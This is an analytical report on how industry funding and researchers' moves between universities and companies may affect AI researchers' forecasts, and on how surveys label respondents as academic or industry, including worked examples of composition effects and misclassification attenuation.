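### Whether money changes judgement

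Much of the evidence that money affects expert judgement comes from medicine. Hagendorff and Meding summarise studies in which doctors said financial incentives did not bias them, although their behaviour showed otherwise. Doctors also tend to assume that small gifts do not affect them, but even a small favour can make people want to return it. Doctors can be influenced without being corrupt or even aware of it, and they often find other reasons for what they do.

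Sponsors can also affect what a whole field learns without changing anyone's mind. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. A scientist with a grant for basic cancer research could report every result honestly, and the companies would still benefit because fewer people were studying cigarettes.

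Much of this does not apply to an anonymous survey. A sponsor cannot reward or punish a forecast it never sees. It also cannot delay an unwelcome result or choose the topic, since the survey's organisers write the questions. A doctor can return a favour by prescribing the sponsor's drug, but an anonymous forecast does not benefit Google. Gratitude might have more effect on questions about harm, where respondents can more easily guess which answer makes the sponsor look good.

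Familiarity with a company is more likely to affect how researchers answer a private survey. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that people come to share a company's views through repeated, friendly contact with it. They do not claim that a doctoral grant consciously biases a professor ten years later. A student who has talked to an Amazon mentor every few weeks for two years brings whatever she has absorbed to a private survey too. Some of it may be accurate information about how quickly the technology is improving, which would not make her forecast less reliable. The medical studies make some influence on private forecasts plausible, but they give little reason to expect a large effect from money alone.

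One reply is that companies choose people who already agree with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that an industry can bias a field by supporting scientists whose topics and methods suit it, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. In AI, a professor who expects language models to transform science can probably write a proposal that Google likes more easily than a professor who considers them a dead end. Professors with company money might then predict earlier dates than their colleagues even if the money had not changed their views.

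Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking applicants for a company award for their forecasts before and after the competition. Suppose the winners' average forecast afterwards is 2042 and the losers' is 2046. If the averages beforehand were 2043 and 2047, both groups moved by one year, so the four-year gap already existed and the money made no difference. If both averages beforehand were 2047, the winners moved four years more than the losers, seemingly because of the award. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers would be more convincing still, because their proposals would be similar in quality. None of the studies described here collected forecasts.

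Another reply is that many academics criticise the companies that fund them. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures support this up to a point. If nearly all the AI ethics professors with known histories had ties, then professors with ties wrote most of that group's work on AI ethics, including any criticism in it. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that much research on fairness treats social problems as technical ones, which is how the companies prefer to see them. Money may have more effect on which criticisms academics make than on whether they criticise at all.

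Social media research offers some support for this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. In work on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose, ties were about as common as in the field overall. The companies themselves don't always treat funding as harmless. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google once dismissed a campaign group's critical research on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

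### What academics say about industry influence

Between May 2022 and March 2023, Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 people from six university AI research networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia, for *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (2024). One interviewee said company money had "gravitational influence" on universities. Some interviewees had changed their research plans to match what companies wanted. Others kept their plans but described them differently, or argued for a broader definition of AI that would include their own work.

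National funding bodies and universities also add to the pressure by rewarding research with practical uses and outside partners, so a professor may need a company partner to win public money or a promotion. One humanities scholar said they would have done more traditional work if free to choose, but that it would not have built a career the university recognised. Several of the academics worried less about company influence than about companies losing interest.

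Those academics saw media hype as a threat because it could give companies unrealistic expectations and lead to disappointment. Perhaps unexpectedly, then, professors who depend on industry money have a reason to play down bold predictions in public, whatever they privately believe. The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, since Berman and colleagues give no counts and found some participants through other participants. The sample also included humanities scholars, who would seldom be invited to a survey of machine learning authors.

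### What authors have to disclose

Few AI researchers used to declare conflicts of interest in their papers. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three. They identified most of the academics with company support through the papers' acknowledgements, where the academics had openly thanked the company without describing the relationship as a conflict. A consulting job or an earlier grant would usually have appeared in neither the acknowledgements nor a conflict-of-interest statement.

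Since 2020, NeurIPS has required the published version of each accepted paper to declare both the funding for the work and the authors' related financial interests outside it. AI conferences also commonly ask authors and reviewers to register their employers and close collaborators, but this is mainly to prevent people from reviewing their colleagues' papers, and readers learn little about funding from it.

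Experience at journals suggests that disclosure rules alone do not produce full disclosure. *Nature* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous three years, *PNAS* from the previous four and *Science* from the previous five. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties within those periods for 42% of the social media papers whose authors had declared no competing interests. Some of these omissions may reflect honest disagreement about what must be disclosed. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know that they should report payments and shares, but they disagree about whether to report past funding, joint work and special access to data.

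Disclosure can also backfire. Hagendorff and Meding describe research by Cain and colleagues in which people who learned of an expert's conflict of interest did not discount the biased advice enough, and sometimes trusted the expert more. Experts who had admitted a conflict could feel freer to exaggerate. Hagendorff and Meding still favour disclosure. It is useful however readers react, because anyone who wants to sort academics by their company ties needs a record of those ties.

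*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that requires more detailed disclosure. Authors must report past and present funding from any company with a financial interest in language models, as well as free computing or model access, shares, and their own or their relatives' jobs at such companies, whether or not they think the tie affected their work. In the paper itself, one author declared a job at NatWest, a bank, and another reported that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for the use of the models.

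## Researchers who move between universities and companies

Grants and part-time posts connect university researchers to companies. Many others change employers, some more than once, and a survey that asks only about the current employer misses these moves. More people move from universities to companies than the other way, and most of those who leave universities for companies are young.

### Where new PhDs go

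The largest movement from universities to companies probably happens at graduation. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2011 and 41.6% stayed in academia. In 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% stayed in academia.

Recent articles still rely on these figures. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese account of how AI companies recruit academics, quotes the 2022 shares. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) says 70% of new PhD graduates "now" go straight into industry, but takes the number from a 2023 paper by Ahmed and colleagues. The 70% figure therefore describes people who finished their doctorates around the time of ChatGPT's release or earlier, and the share may have changed since then.

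### Professors who left between 2004 and 2018

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied whether students founded fewer AI start-ups after their universities lost AI professors. To find out who had left, they searched LinkedIn for professors who mentioned subjects such as machine learning, and for 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for three large AI conferences. After they removed everyone who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, 4,086 profiles remained.

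They then found 211 professors at North American universities who had started working for a company. Of these, 149 joined existing firms and 62 founded start-ups. The yearly number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of these professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Banks such as JP Morgan also recruited some.

Of the 211 professors Gofman and Jin counted as leaving for companies, 70 kept their university affiliation, so a third of the "departures" were really dual affiliations. Gofman and Jin dated each departure from the first day of the company job and had no separate category for professors who later came back. They probably also missed some departures, because their LinkedIn sample included an average of 71% of the AI professors at the four universities they checked.

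Of the 211, 143 had tenure and 68 were assistant professors. Tenured professors weren't necessarily more likely to leave, because there may have been more of them to begin with. At universities that lost at least one AI professor in a given year, those who left accounted for around 5% of citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018. Part of that rise must come from more people leaving, but companies were clearly not hiring only minor figures.

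### Careers traced through papers

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues reconstructed careers from the addresses on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. For each year, they assigned a researcher to the institution that appeared on most of that person's papers, so someone with two papers from a university and one from a company was counted as a university researcher that year. This rule prevents a summer internship from being counted as a career change, but it leaves the study with almost no information about short stays.

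Jurowetzki and colleagues kept only researchers whose publications spanned at least five years and continued to 2015 or later. Of the 60,701 who remained, 89% had spent their whole observed career in academia and 3% in industry. The other 8%, or 4,751 people, had started in academia and later spent at least a year mainly at a company. Moves from industry to academia were less common but not negligible. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggested that some of these people were academics who had not enjoyed working at a company, but they did not test this. Their main analysis does not separate people who returned to academia from those who stayed in industry.

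They also modelled which researchers were most likely to move to a company in a given year. Younger researchers moved more often than senior ones. Other things being equal, the chance was about 19% higher for people who had published on deep learning that year and about 20% higher for men. Each doubling of a researcher's total citations was associated with an increase of about 30% in that chance. Prestige also mattered, and a quarter of moves out of the five top-ranked universities were into industry.

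Researchers with many company coauthors at first seemed more likely to move to a company, but they were less likely to once the model included their citations and number of papers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that joint work with a company is the first step towards a job there. Jurowetzki and colleagues thought companies might prefer people who do basic research. Academics who already work with a company may also have less reason to join one.

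In 2025, Jurowetzki, Hain and two new colleagues used a different database for *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* and again found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

### Careers traced through payrolls

Studies based on papers lose track of people who stop publishing, as many do when they join a company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by linking people who have published AI papers to US payroll records. It tracks 42,000 researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they kept publishing. It классifies them as academics if their best-paid job was at a university or similar institution, and as industry researchers otherwise.

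By this definition, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Over the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Money was probably one reason, since academics who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar academics who moved to another university.

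The academics in these percentages include doctoral students with paid teaching or research jobs, so some of the exits are graduations. A student who writes two AI papers and then becomes a programmer at a bank counts as an AI researcher in industry for years afterwards. "Industry" also includes hospitals, which were a common destination for academics over 45.

Akcigit and colleagues' data end before ChatGPT, and the evidence on departures since then is much rougher. 爱范儿 reports that *The Atlantic* counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies in 2026. We can't compare this count with Gofman and Jin's 211, because *The Atlantic* included people from every subject and counted everyone at the companies, not just those who arrived in a given period. Zhang reports that Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026,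 but Gonzalez gave no number.

The three studies could also classify the same person differently. Ines Halloran holds a university chair and works two days a week at a frontier lab. Gofman and Jin would count her as a partial departure. Jurowetzki and colleagues would classify her as an academic for the year if most of her papers listed the university as her affiliation. Akcigit and colleagues would place her in industry if the lab paid her more for two days than the university did for three.

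### Returns and short stays

About 70% of the people who left academia in Akcigit and colleagues' data stayed in industry over the next five years, which suggests that up to three in ten went back. At the 2021 rate, a group of 1,000 academics would lose 34 people a year to industry and eventually regain up to about ten of them. Some of those who returned may never have resigned, because a professor on unpaid leave is on the company's payroll and looks the same in the records as one who left.

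The 70% figure is consistent with Gonzalez's prediction that most of his colleagues on leave will stay at the labs, although it comes from a period when the labs had less to offer. *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, describes a recent case. Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois, had been on leave at Anthropic and decided to give up his university post that autumn to stay at Anthropic.

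Other academics earn outside money while staying at their universities. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers had more than one job, up from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016. Some of these second jobs were not at companies, but the figures also leave out most consulting, because payroll records do not cover contractors' fees.

### Why the present job is a poor summary

A survey that classifies researchers by current employer would count a professor who has just returned from three years at a frontier lab as an academic, but would count a scientist who joined the same lab six months ago, straight after her PhD, as an industry researcher.

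The professor has spent six times as long inside the lab as the new scientist. He has used several generations of models before their release, is friends with some of the people who build them and may still own shares. The scientist formed most of her ideas about AI progress at a university, from her supervisor and from papers anyone can read. If working at a lab gradually changes what people expect, it should have changed his forecast more than hers. Even a doctoral student who has spent three summers at labs has been there for nine months, longer than the new scientist has.

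But the professor's inside information is going out of date. The public can now use the models he once saw early, and he no longer sees new ones before their release, whereas the scientist can look at this week's results. A researcher's current employer is therefore a reasonable guide to whether they have access to unreleased systems, but a bad guide to whether they have absorbed a company's outlook or have a financial interest in its success.

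Survey organisers could also ask how long respondents have worked at AI companies in total, when their last such job ended, and whether they still hold shares. They could then report the answers of former lab staff separately instead of averaging them with those of professors who have never worked at a company.

### How moves change the averages

When researchers move between universities and companies, the average forecast in both sectors can change even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect.

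Suppose four academics expect human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and two industry researchers expect it in 5 and 9. One of the academics then takes a company job:

| Who moves | Academic forecasts | Academic mean | Industry forecasts | Industry mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 5, 9 | 7 | 18 |
| The academic who says 10 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 5, 9, 10 | 8 | 22 |
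| The academic who says 20 | 10, 30, 40 | 26.7 | 5, 9, 20 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| The academic who says 40 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 5, 9, 40 | 18 | 2 |

If the academic who says 10 moves, both means rise. Someone who saw only the means would think that both sectors had become more sceptical and that academics had changed more. If the academic who says 40 moves, the sectors seem to have almost reached agreement. The mean for all six people stays at 19 years whoever moves.

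The academic who says 20 is a less obvious case. Her forecast is earlier than the academic average, so her departure raises that average, yet the gap still shrinks because she raises the industry average by more. In general, if there are *n* academics with a mean of *A* and *m* industry researchers with a mean of *I*, an academic with forecast *x* who moves to industry changes the gap by:

(*A* − *x*) / (*n* − 1) − (*x* − *I*) / (*m* + 1)

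In this example, that is zero when *x* is 16, halfway between the two means. For large groups of similar size, the dividing line is always close to halfway. So an academic who moves widens the gap only if her forecast was already closer to the industry mean than to the academic one.

Using medians instead of means doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the medians also starts at 18 years, and it grows to 21 if the academic who says 10 moves to industry, or shrinks to 11 if the one who says 40 moves. Going back to academia has similar effects. If the industry researcher who says 9 took a university post, the academic mean would fall to 21.8 and the gap between the means to 16.8.

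One move can change the mean a great deal in a group of six, but the effect is slower in a realistic population. If 1,000 academics have a mean forecast of 25 years, and the 34 who leave in a year have a mean of 15, the mean for those who remain rises by about four months. If another 34 people with a mean of 15 left every year and nobody joined, the mean would be about five years higher after a decade. Composition effects are therefore a minor concern when two surveys are a year apart, but over a decade they could create or hide a modest gap between the sectors.

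### Comparing surveys from different years

Moves between universities and companies cannot explain a change in the combined forecast of all respondents, as long as the survey still reaches the people who moved. For example, the forecast date that shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys combined all respondents' answers, so it doesn't depend on who is labelled academic or industry.

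Surveys that recruit through publications may lose researchers who move to companies, though. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing nearly two-thirds fewer papers than similar academics who had changed universities. Industry employed more than two-thirds of AI researchers by 2019 but produced only about a third of AI papers. Suppose the academic who says 10 joins a company and stops publishing, so she doesn't get an invitation to the next survey. The academic mean is then 30 and the industry mean is still 7, a gap of 23 years. The pooled mean also rises, from 19 to 20.8.

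It isn't clear whether real moves have widened or narrowed the gap, because none of these studies recorded the movers' forecasts. The studies did find that movers tend to be young and highly cited, but this helps little, because Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts. Moves could widen the gap if people who expect rapid progress are especially keen to join frontier labs, or narrow it if academics who leave for hospitals or banks have ordinary academic views.

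Organisers could check for a composition effect by asking respondents where they worked during the earlier survey. They could then calculate the new gap twice, once by current sector and once by former sector. In the example, the gap by former sector stays at 18 years regardless of who moves, so any change in the gap by current sector must come from the move. This works even if the two surveys reach different people, though following the same people would be more precise. Respondents who were students during the earlier survey should form a separate group, since most new PhDs go to companies and would otherwise count as academics who had moved.

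## How surveys decide who counts as academic or industry

Survey organisers can learn a respondent's sector from the affiliation listed on a paper, an email domain, the list they found the person on, or the respondent's own answer. These sources nearly always agree for a professor with no company ties or an engineer who has never worked at a university, but they may differ for someone with two posts, such as Ines Halloran, partly because they date from different times.

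### Five ways to assign a sector

When a survey builds its sampling frame from publications, it has a listed affiliation for everyone in the frame, including people who never reply. However, that affiliation dates from around the time the author finished the paper. An author who changes jobs before publication may list the old employer, the new one or both. An intern may list the company on the summer's work and the university on everything else. Listed affiliations also don't show consulting, shareholdings or unpublished company work.

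Email domains are even easier to sort, since many university addresses end in ".edu" or ".ac.uk". But a professor on leave usually keeps her university account, and a personal address doesn't identify an employer. Surveys sent to old addresses also miss some people who have changed jobs. Grace and colleagues found addresses for 92% of the roughly 21,800 authors on their list, but 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses didn't work. Employers tend to close the accounts of people who leave, so authors who had recently changed jobs were probably more likely to miss the invitation.

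Some organisers draw up a separate list for each group and label people by the list they are on. They label highly cited authors as computer scientists, and people whom a company credits for work on a model as industry researchers. These labels reflect why the organisers considered someone an expert, and they can be out of date. If "computer scientist" is used to mean "academic", the label may have been wrong from the start, because some highly cited authors have always worked for companies.

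Asking respondents for their main employer gives a current label, but "main" can refer to hours, pay or job security. A professor who spends four days a week at a company might still name the university, because her permanent post is there.

A question that lets respondents tick every sector they work in is the only one of the five methods designed to reveal dual affiliations. It doesn't distinguish working in a sector one day a month from working in it four days a week, and respondents with company shares or a company research grant have no reason to tick "industry" if the question is about jobs. The organisers must also decide how to count people who tick both boxes. If 60 of 100 respondents tick only "university", 25 tick only "company" and 15 tick both, the academic group can have 60 or 75 members and the industry group 25 or 40, depending on where those 15 are counted.

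### Looking people up

Organisers can also look up each person online, whether or not that person replied. Grace and colleagues did this for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and described the results as "our best guesses from available public data". They sent the invitations in October 2023 to people who published in 2022, so the address on a paper could have been almost two years old. A personal website may be more recent if its owner has updated it.

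*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey that used the same approach on a larger scale. The researchers invited authors from two leading 2018 machine learning conferences, then looked up the workplaces of all 524 people who replied and of 446 randomly chosen people who did not. The paper reports 2,652 invitations, but a companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports 3,030 for the same number of replies, so the response rate is either 20% or 17%.

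Unusually, Zhang and colleagues let one person count as both academic and industry. They recorded 80% of respondents as working in academia and 35% in industry. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents, about 79 people, were counted in both. The overlap is larger if some respondents worked in neither sector, for example at a government laboratory.

At least 15 of the 80 percentage points for academia therefore come from people who also had an industry label, or nearly one academic in five. In Akcigit and colleagues' payroll data, 11.5% of academic AI researchers had more than one job between 2017 and 2021. Zhang and colleagues' figure may be higher partly because a third of their respondents were PhD students, who often mention internships on their websites.

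Their statistical model of the forecasts leaves out this detail. It has a single yes-or-no variable for an academic workplace, so a professor who also works for a company presumably counts the same as one who doesn't.

### Asking respondents

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by a team at University College London that asked respondents where they worked. The team found people through a public archive of papers, which it chose partly because researchers at companies also use it. In June 2024 it wrote to 99,516 people with papers from January 2020 to February 2024. It offered no payment and analysed 4,260 replies.

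Some of these papers were more than four years old. At the 2021 rates in Akcigit and colleagues' data, about 13% of academics would move to industry over four years, and about 24% of those under 40, ignoring anyone who returned. Labels based on the oldest papers would have been wrong for many people. The team avoided this by asking respondents directly.

According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 23% worked in industry or the public sector. The industry share is therefore below 23% if any respondents worked in the public sector. The 77% also includes staff of research institutes outside universities, so it is not purely academic. O'Donovan and colleagues overlook this when they write in their conclusion that more than 75% of respondents "worked in universities". The survey answers do contain finer detail, since they compare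 universities, companies and the public sector elsewhere in the paper.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) groups researchers by primary occupation: 240 in academia, 59 in industry and 24 in government or non-profit organisations, while 8 preferred not to answer. Students count as academics, whoever pays for their studies. Researchers at non-profit institutes are grouped with government employees, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues include them with university staff in their 77%.

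### The panel with two sets of labels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel labels people twice, first by the list they were invited from and then by their own answer. Murphy and colleagues began their computer science lists with the 200 most cited authors, 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of top-rated papers at two conferences. The only computer science list that required a university job was added later and consisted of leading professors at ten top departments.

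For industry, Murphy and colleagues first found 209 people who had worked on models from leading labs. They also identified 370 engineers and research staff at private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as the self-driving car company Waymo and the data company Databricks. Most people on the original industry lists therefore came from companies chosen for how much money they had raised, many of which do not train frontier models. The researchers had to use their judgement to classify some others, including people recommended by earlier invitees.

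When people enrol, they give their primary affiliation, and the organisers move them to another group if necessary. A scientist on the citation list who now works at a frontier lab joins the industry group. These moves made a large difference to the industry group. Of its 76 final members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, 21 work at other top AI companies or came from the lists of model contributors, and 35, almost half, came from the computer science lists, recommendations or other categories.

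The industry group therefore has a quite academic background. Its members have a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists, although Murphy and colleagues had citation data for only 59% of the industry group. A typical company engineer who has published little would be unusual in this group.

The computer science group also overlaps only partly with the panel's academics. Of its 76 members, 41 are professors. The rest include PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and staff of research institutes, some of them outside universities. Many of the panel's academics are in other groups. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors, and the policy group includes people from a Stanford institute. Comparing the panel's computer scientists with its industry group therefore only roughly compares universities with companies.

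Murphy and colleagues still use the original labels for weighting. They give some answers more weight than others so that the respondents resemble the people they first set out to reach. Their method, raking, is standard in polling and adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another, such as age, gender and lab employment, until the sample roughly matches the target on all of them. The original lists define the target, so the scientist who moved to a lab still counts as a computer scientist in the target population, even though their answers appear in the industry results.

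The organisers have a practical reason for this apparent inconsistency. They know the current affiliation only of people who enrolled. If they corrected those labels and left everyone else's alone, they would be comparing a sample with new labels to a population with old ones. The drawback is that the target may not reflect how many of the people on the lists now work in industry.

The sector shares that these surveys report are hard to compare:

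| Survey | Source of the label | Shares of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Public information | Academia 80%, industry 35%, with some people in both |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Respondents | Universities and research organisations 77%, industry and public sector 23% |
| *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025 | Respondents' primary occupation | Academia 73%, industry 18%, government and non-profit 7%, undisclosed 2% |
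| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Respondents' primary affiliation | Computer science 22%, industry 22%, economics 20%, policy 35% |

In three of the four surveys, industry accounts for less than a quarter of respondents, so an average over all respondents in a typical survey mostly reflects people at universities. By contrast, Akcigit and colleagues, using a much broader payroll count, found that 68% of US AI researchers worked in industry in 2019.

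### Six hard cases

The next table shows how the five methods would probably label six people with less straightforward careers. "List" means the list that led to the invitation.

| Person | Address on a paper | Email domain | List | Main employer | Tick all that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who spends 80% of her time at a company | Either or both | Probably academic | Academic from a university list, industry from a model's credits | Either | Both |
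| Professor on a two-year leave at a lab | Academic on older papers, industry or both on newer ones | Probably academic | Academic, if it predates the leave | Probably industry | Both, if she counts the post she is on leave from |
| PhD student with company funding, now an intern | Academic, industry or both | Academic | Academic | Academic | Academic or both |
| Professor with shares in a start-up | Academic | Academic | Academic | Academic | Academic, unless he also has a job there |
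| Lab scientist with an adjunct university title | Industry or both | Industry | Industry from a model's credits, academic from a university list | Industry | Both |
| Researcher at a non-profit institute | Neither | Neither | Depends on the list | Neither, if the form allows it | Neither, if the form allows it |

The professor with start-up shares gets the same label in every column, but this agreement is misleading because all five methods are based on where people work, so they miss his shares. Organisers who want to identify academics with no industry ties would have to ask directly about shares, consulting and research funding.

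The professor on leave could be classed as "industry" because of her current access to unreleased models, or as "academic" because of her permanent post. The form could include an instruction on which employer people on leave should name, but the answer would then reflect only one of these facts for everyone in her position.

The student is the most likely of the six to be misclassified by accident. One internship paper with the company's address can lead a survey to count him as an industry researcher for a year or more after he has returned to his university. If he names his main employer instead, the survey counts him as an academic, and the results include neither his funding nor his three months at the company.

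Survey organisers have no agreed way to classify researchers at non-profit institutes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could class them as computer scientists or policy experts, depending on their work. It counts staff of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, as policy experts. If a form offered only academia and industry, these researchers would have to choose a sector they don't work in.

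On a tick-all-that-apply form, a professor who works mostly for a company and a company lab scientist with an adjunct title can both tick "university" and "company". Yet the professor may supervise several students, while the scientist may give one lecture a year. Asking what share of their working time they spend at each would distinguish them.

### Who replies

Even if a survey classifies everyone correctly, it can misrepresent a sector when few people from that sector take part. People at the leading labs made up 18% of Murphy and colleagues' target population but only 8% of the respondents. The leading labs were the ten behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. If the organisers had invited everyone in a single round, these percentages would mean that a person at one of these labs was about 40% as likely to take part as someone elsewhere. The real figure may differ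 somewhat because they invited some respondents later.

The original lists show a similar pattern for industry as a whole. Of the 1,640 people on the industry lists, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 61 of the 719 people (8.5%) on the computer science lists.

Money may be part of the reason, since the $2,000 the panel pays experts for a full year of monthly surveys is worth more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at a frontier lab. Confidentiality probably matters too. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panel members skip questions because they have inside information. The survey therefore lacks answers to those questions from the people whose knowledge makes a comparison with academics interesting.

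Weighting raised the share of leading-lab staff from 8% to 16% by counting their answers roughly twice as heavily. This helps only if the lab employees who replied have similar views to their colleagues who didn't. The panel's main conclusions didn't change with weighting. Murphy and colleagues used unweighted answers to test statistically for differences between groups.

### Where the figure of 1.5 comes from

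On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results argued that the survey's selection effects were modest. The commenter wrote that some groups were "about 1.5x more likely to fill out the survey" than others, such as academics than people in industry, and junior authors than senior ones. The announcement gives no response rates by sector.

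The commenter was probably rounding figures from an appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper. In that appendix, people in industry replied at 61% of the base rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69%. Dividing 1 by these numbers gives about 1.6 and 1.4.

But if the base rate means the response rate of all invited authors, these figures compare industry with everyone, including industry itself. The rate for academics alone must be higher than the overall rate, because industry pulls the overall rate down. If *s* is the share of invited authors who work in industry, and all the others are academics, then academics were more likely to reply by a factor of:

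(1 − 0.61*s*) / [0.61 × (1 − *s*)]

If a quarter of the invited authors worked in industry, academics would have been about 1.9 times as likely to reply as industry authors. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 17% of academics and 9% of industry authors would have replied, and industry's share would have fallen from 25% of those invited to 15% of respondents. The ratio is above 1.6 for any value of *s*, so 1.5 is too low, although the labels used in the calculation were partly guesses.

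Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the size of this imbalance also depends on where people with two affiliations go. If everyone they looked up worked in at least one of the two sectors, the shares are:

| Label | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 65% | 64% |
| Both | 15% | 4% |
| Industry only | 20% | 32% |
| Any industry label | 35% | 36% |

Researchers with an industry label were about as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but those with an industry label and no academic label were much less common among respondents.

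However, the figures for people with both labels are hard to take literally, because they imply that nearly half of the invited people with two affiliations replied, compared with about a fifth of everyone invited. Some nonrespondents may have worked in neither sector, which would mean that more than 4% of nonrespondents had both labels. PhD students were also more common among respondents, at 33% compared with 20%, and if Zhang and colleagues counted internships as industry jobs, that would have increased the overlap.

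## What wrong labels do to a measured difference

A survey may count a scientist at an industry lab as an academic if her last paper still carries her old university address. If industry researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, her forecast moves the academic average towards the industry one. An academic counted as an industry researcher likewise moves the industry average towards the academic one. Such labelling errors, which statisticians call misclassification, usually shrink the measured gap, an effect known as attenuation.

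### The attenuation formula

Let *A* be the mean forecast of all the academics in a survey, in years from now, and *I* the mean forecast of all the industry researchers. A share *a* of the people labelled academic really belong to industry, and a share *b* of those labelled industry are really academics. If mislabelled people forecast like the rest of their true sector on average, then each labelled group is a simple mixture:

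Mean of those labelled academic = (1 − *a*)*A* + *aI*

Mean of those labelled industry = (1 − *b*)*I* + *bA*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *A* multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), minus *I* multiplied by the same number:

Measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (*A* − *I*)

Suppose academics say 30 years and industry researchers say 20, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10. The labelled academics then average 28.5 years and the labelled industry researchers average 21, so the measured gap is 7.5 years when the true gap is 10.

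Bross showed in 1954 that misclassification can badly distort comparisons of proportions. In 1968, *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, by Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, extended an earlier formula for disease rates to cover errors in both the disease and the group. If the two groups are equal in size and each kind of error has a 10% chance, the measured difference is only 64% of the true one. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, derived how much errors in a yes-or-no variable, such as sector, shrink its estimated effect.

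Their version applies to yes-or-no survey questions, where some respondents misread the question and others have the wrong sector label. Misreadings are less of a problem for forecasts in years. If they make dates too early as often as too late, they add noise but do not shrink the gap between the means.

### Why a small error rate can matter

The shares *a* and *b* describe the labelled groups, whereas error rates are the chances that the organisers mislabel an academic or an industry researcher. Farahat (2026) stresses this distinction in *Who Is the Regression About?* because even a low error rate can badly contaminate a small group.

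If a survey's organisers mislabel 5% of its 800 academics and 5% of its 200 industry researchers, 40 academics end up in the industry group and 10 industry researchers in the academic group. Mislabelled people then make up 1.3% of the 770 in the academic group but 17.4% of the 230 in the industry group, and the measured gap between the groups is 81% of the true one. With 500 people in each sector, the same error rate would make the measured gap 90% of the true one.

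Farahat's data contain a more extreme case, in which a language model labelled job advertisements as remote or not. In the category where remote jobs were rarest, it wrongly labelled only 10 of 3,502 non-remote jobs as remote, an error rate of 0.3%. But it labelled only 26 jobs in that category as remote, so 38% of those labels were wrong. Industry researchers are a minority in most AI surveys, so a few mislabelled academics can likewise change the industry average noticeably.

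### When the mislabelled people are unusual

The formula fails if mislabelled people forecast differently from others in their true sector. This is a concern for AI surveys because organisers are most likely to mislabel people who hold two posts or have just moved between sectors, and these people may have unusual views.

Take two labelled groups of 100 people. In the academic group, 85 really are academics and say 30 years on average, while 15 belong to industry. In the industry group, 90 are industry researchers who say 20 years, and 10 are academics. The table compares the measured gap with the true gap between all 95 academics and all 105 industry researchers:

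| What the mislabelled people say | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same as their true sector: industry 20, academics 30 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Halfway between the sectors: all 25 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| The same as the group they are wrongly in: industry 30, academics 20 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Industry 10, academics 30 | 11.4 | 6 |

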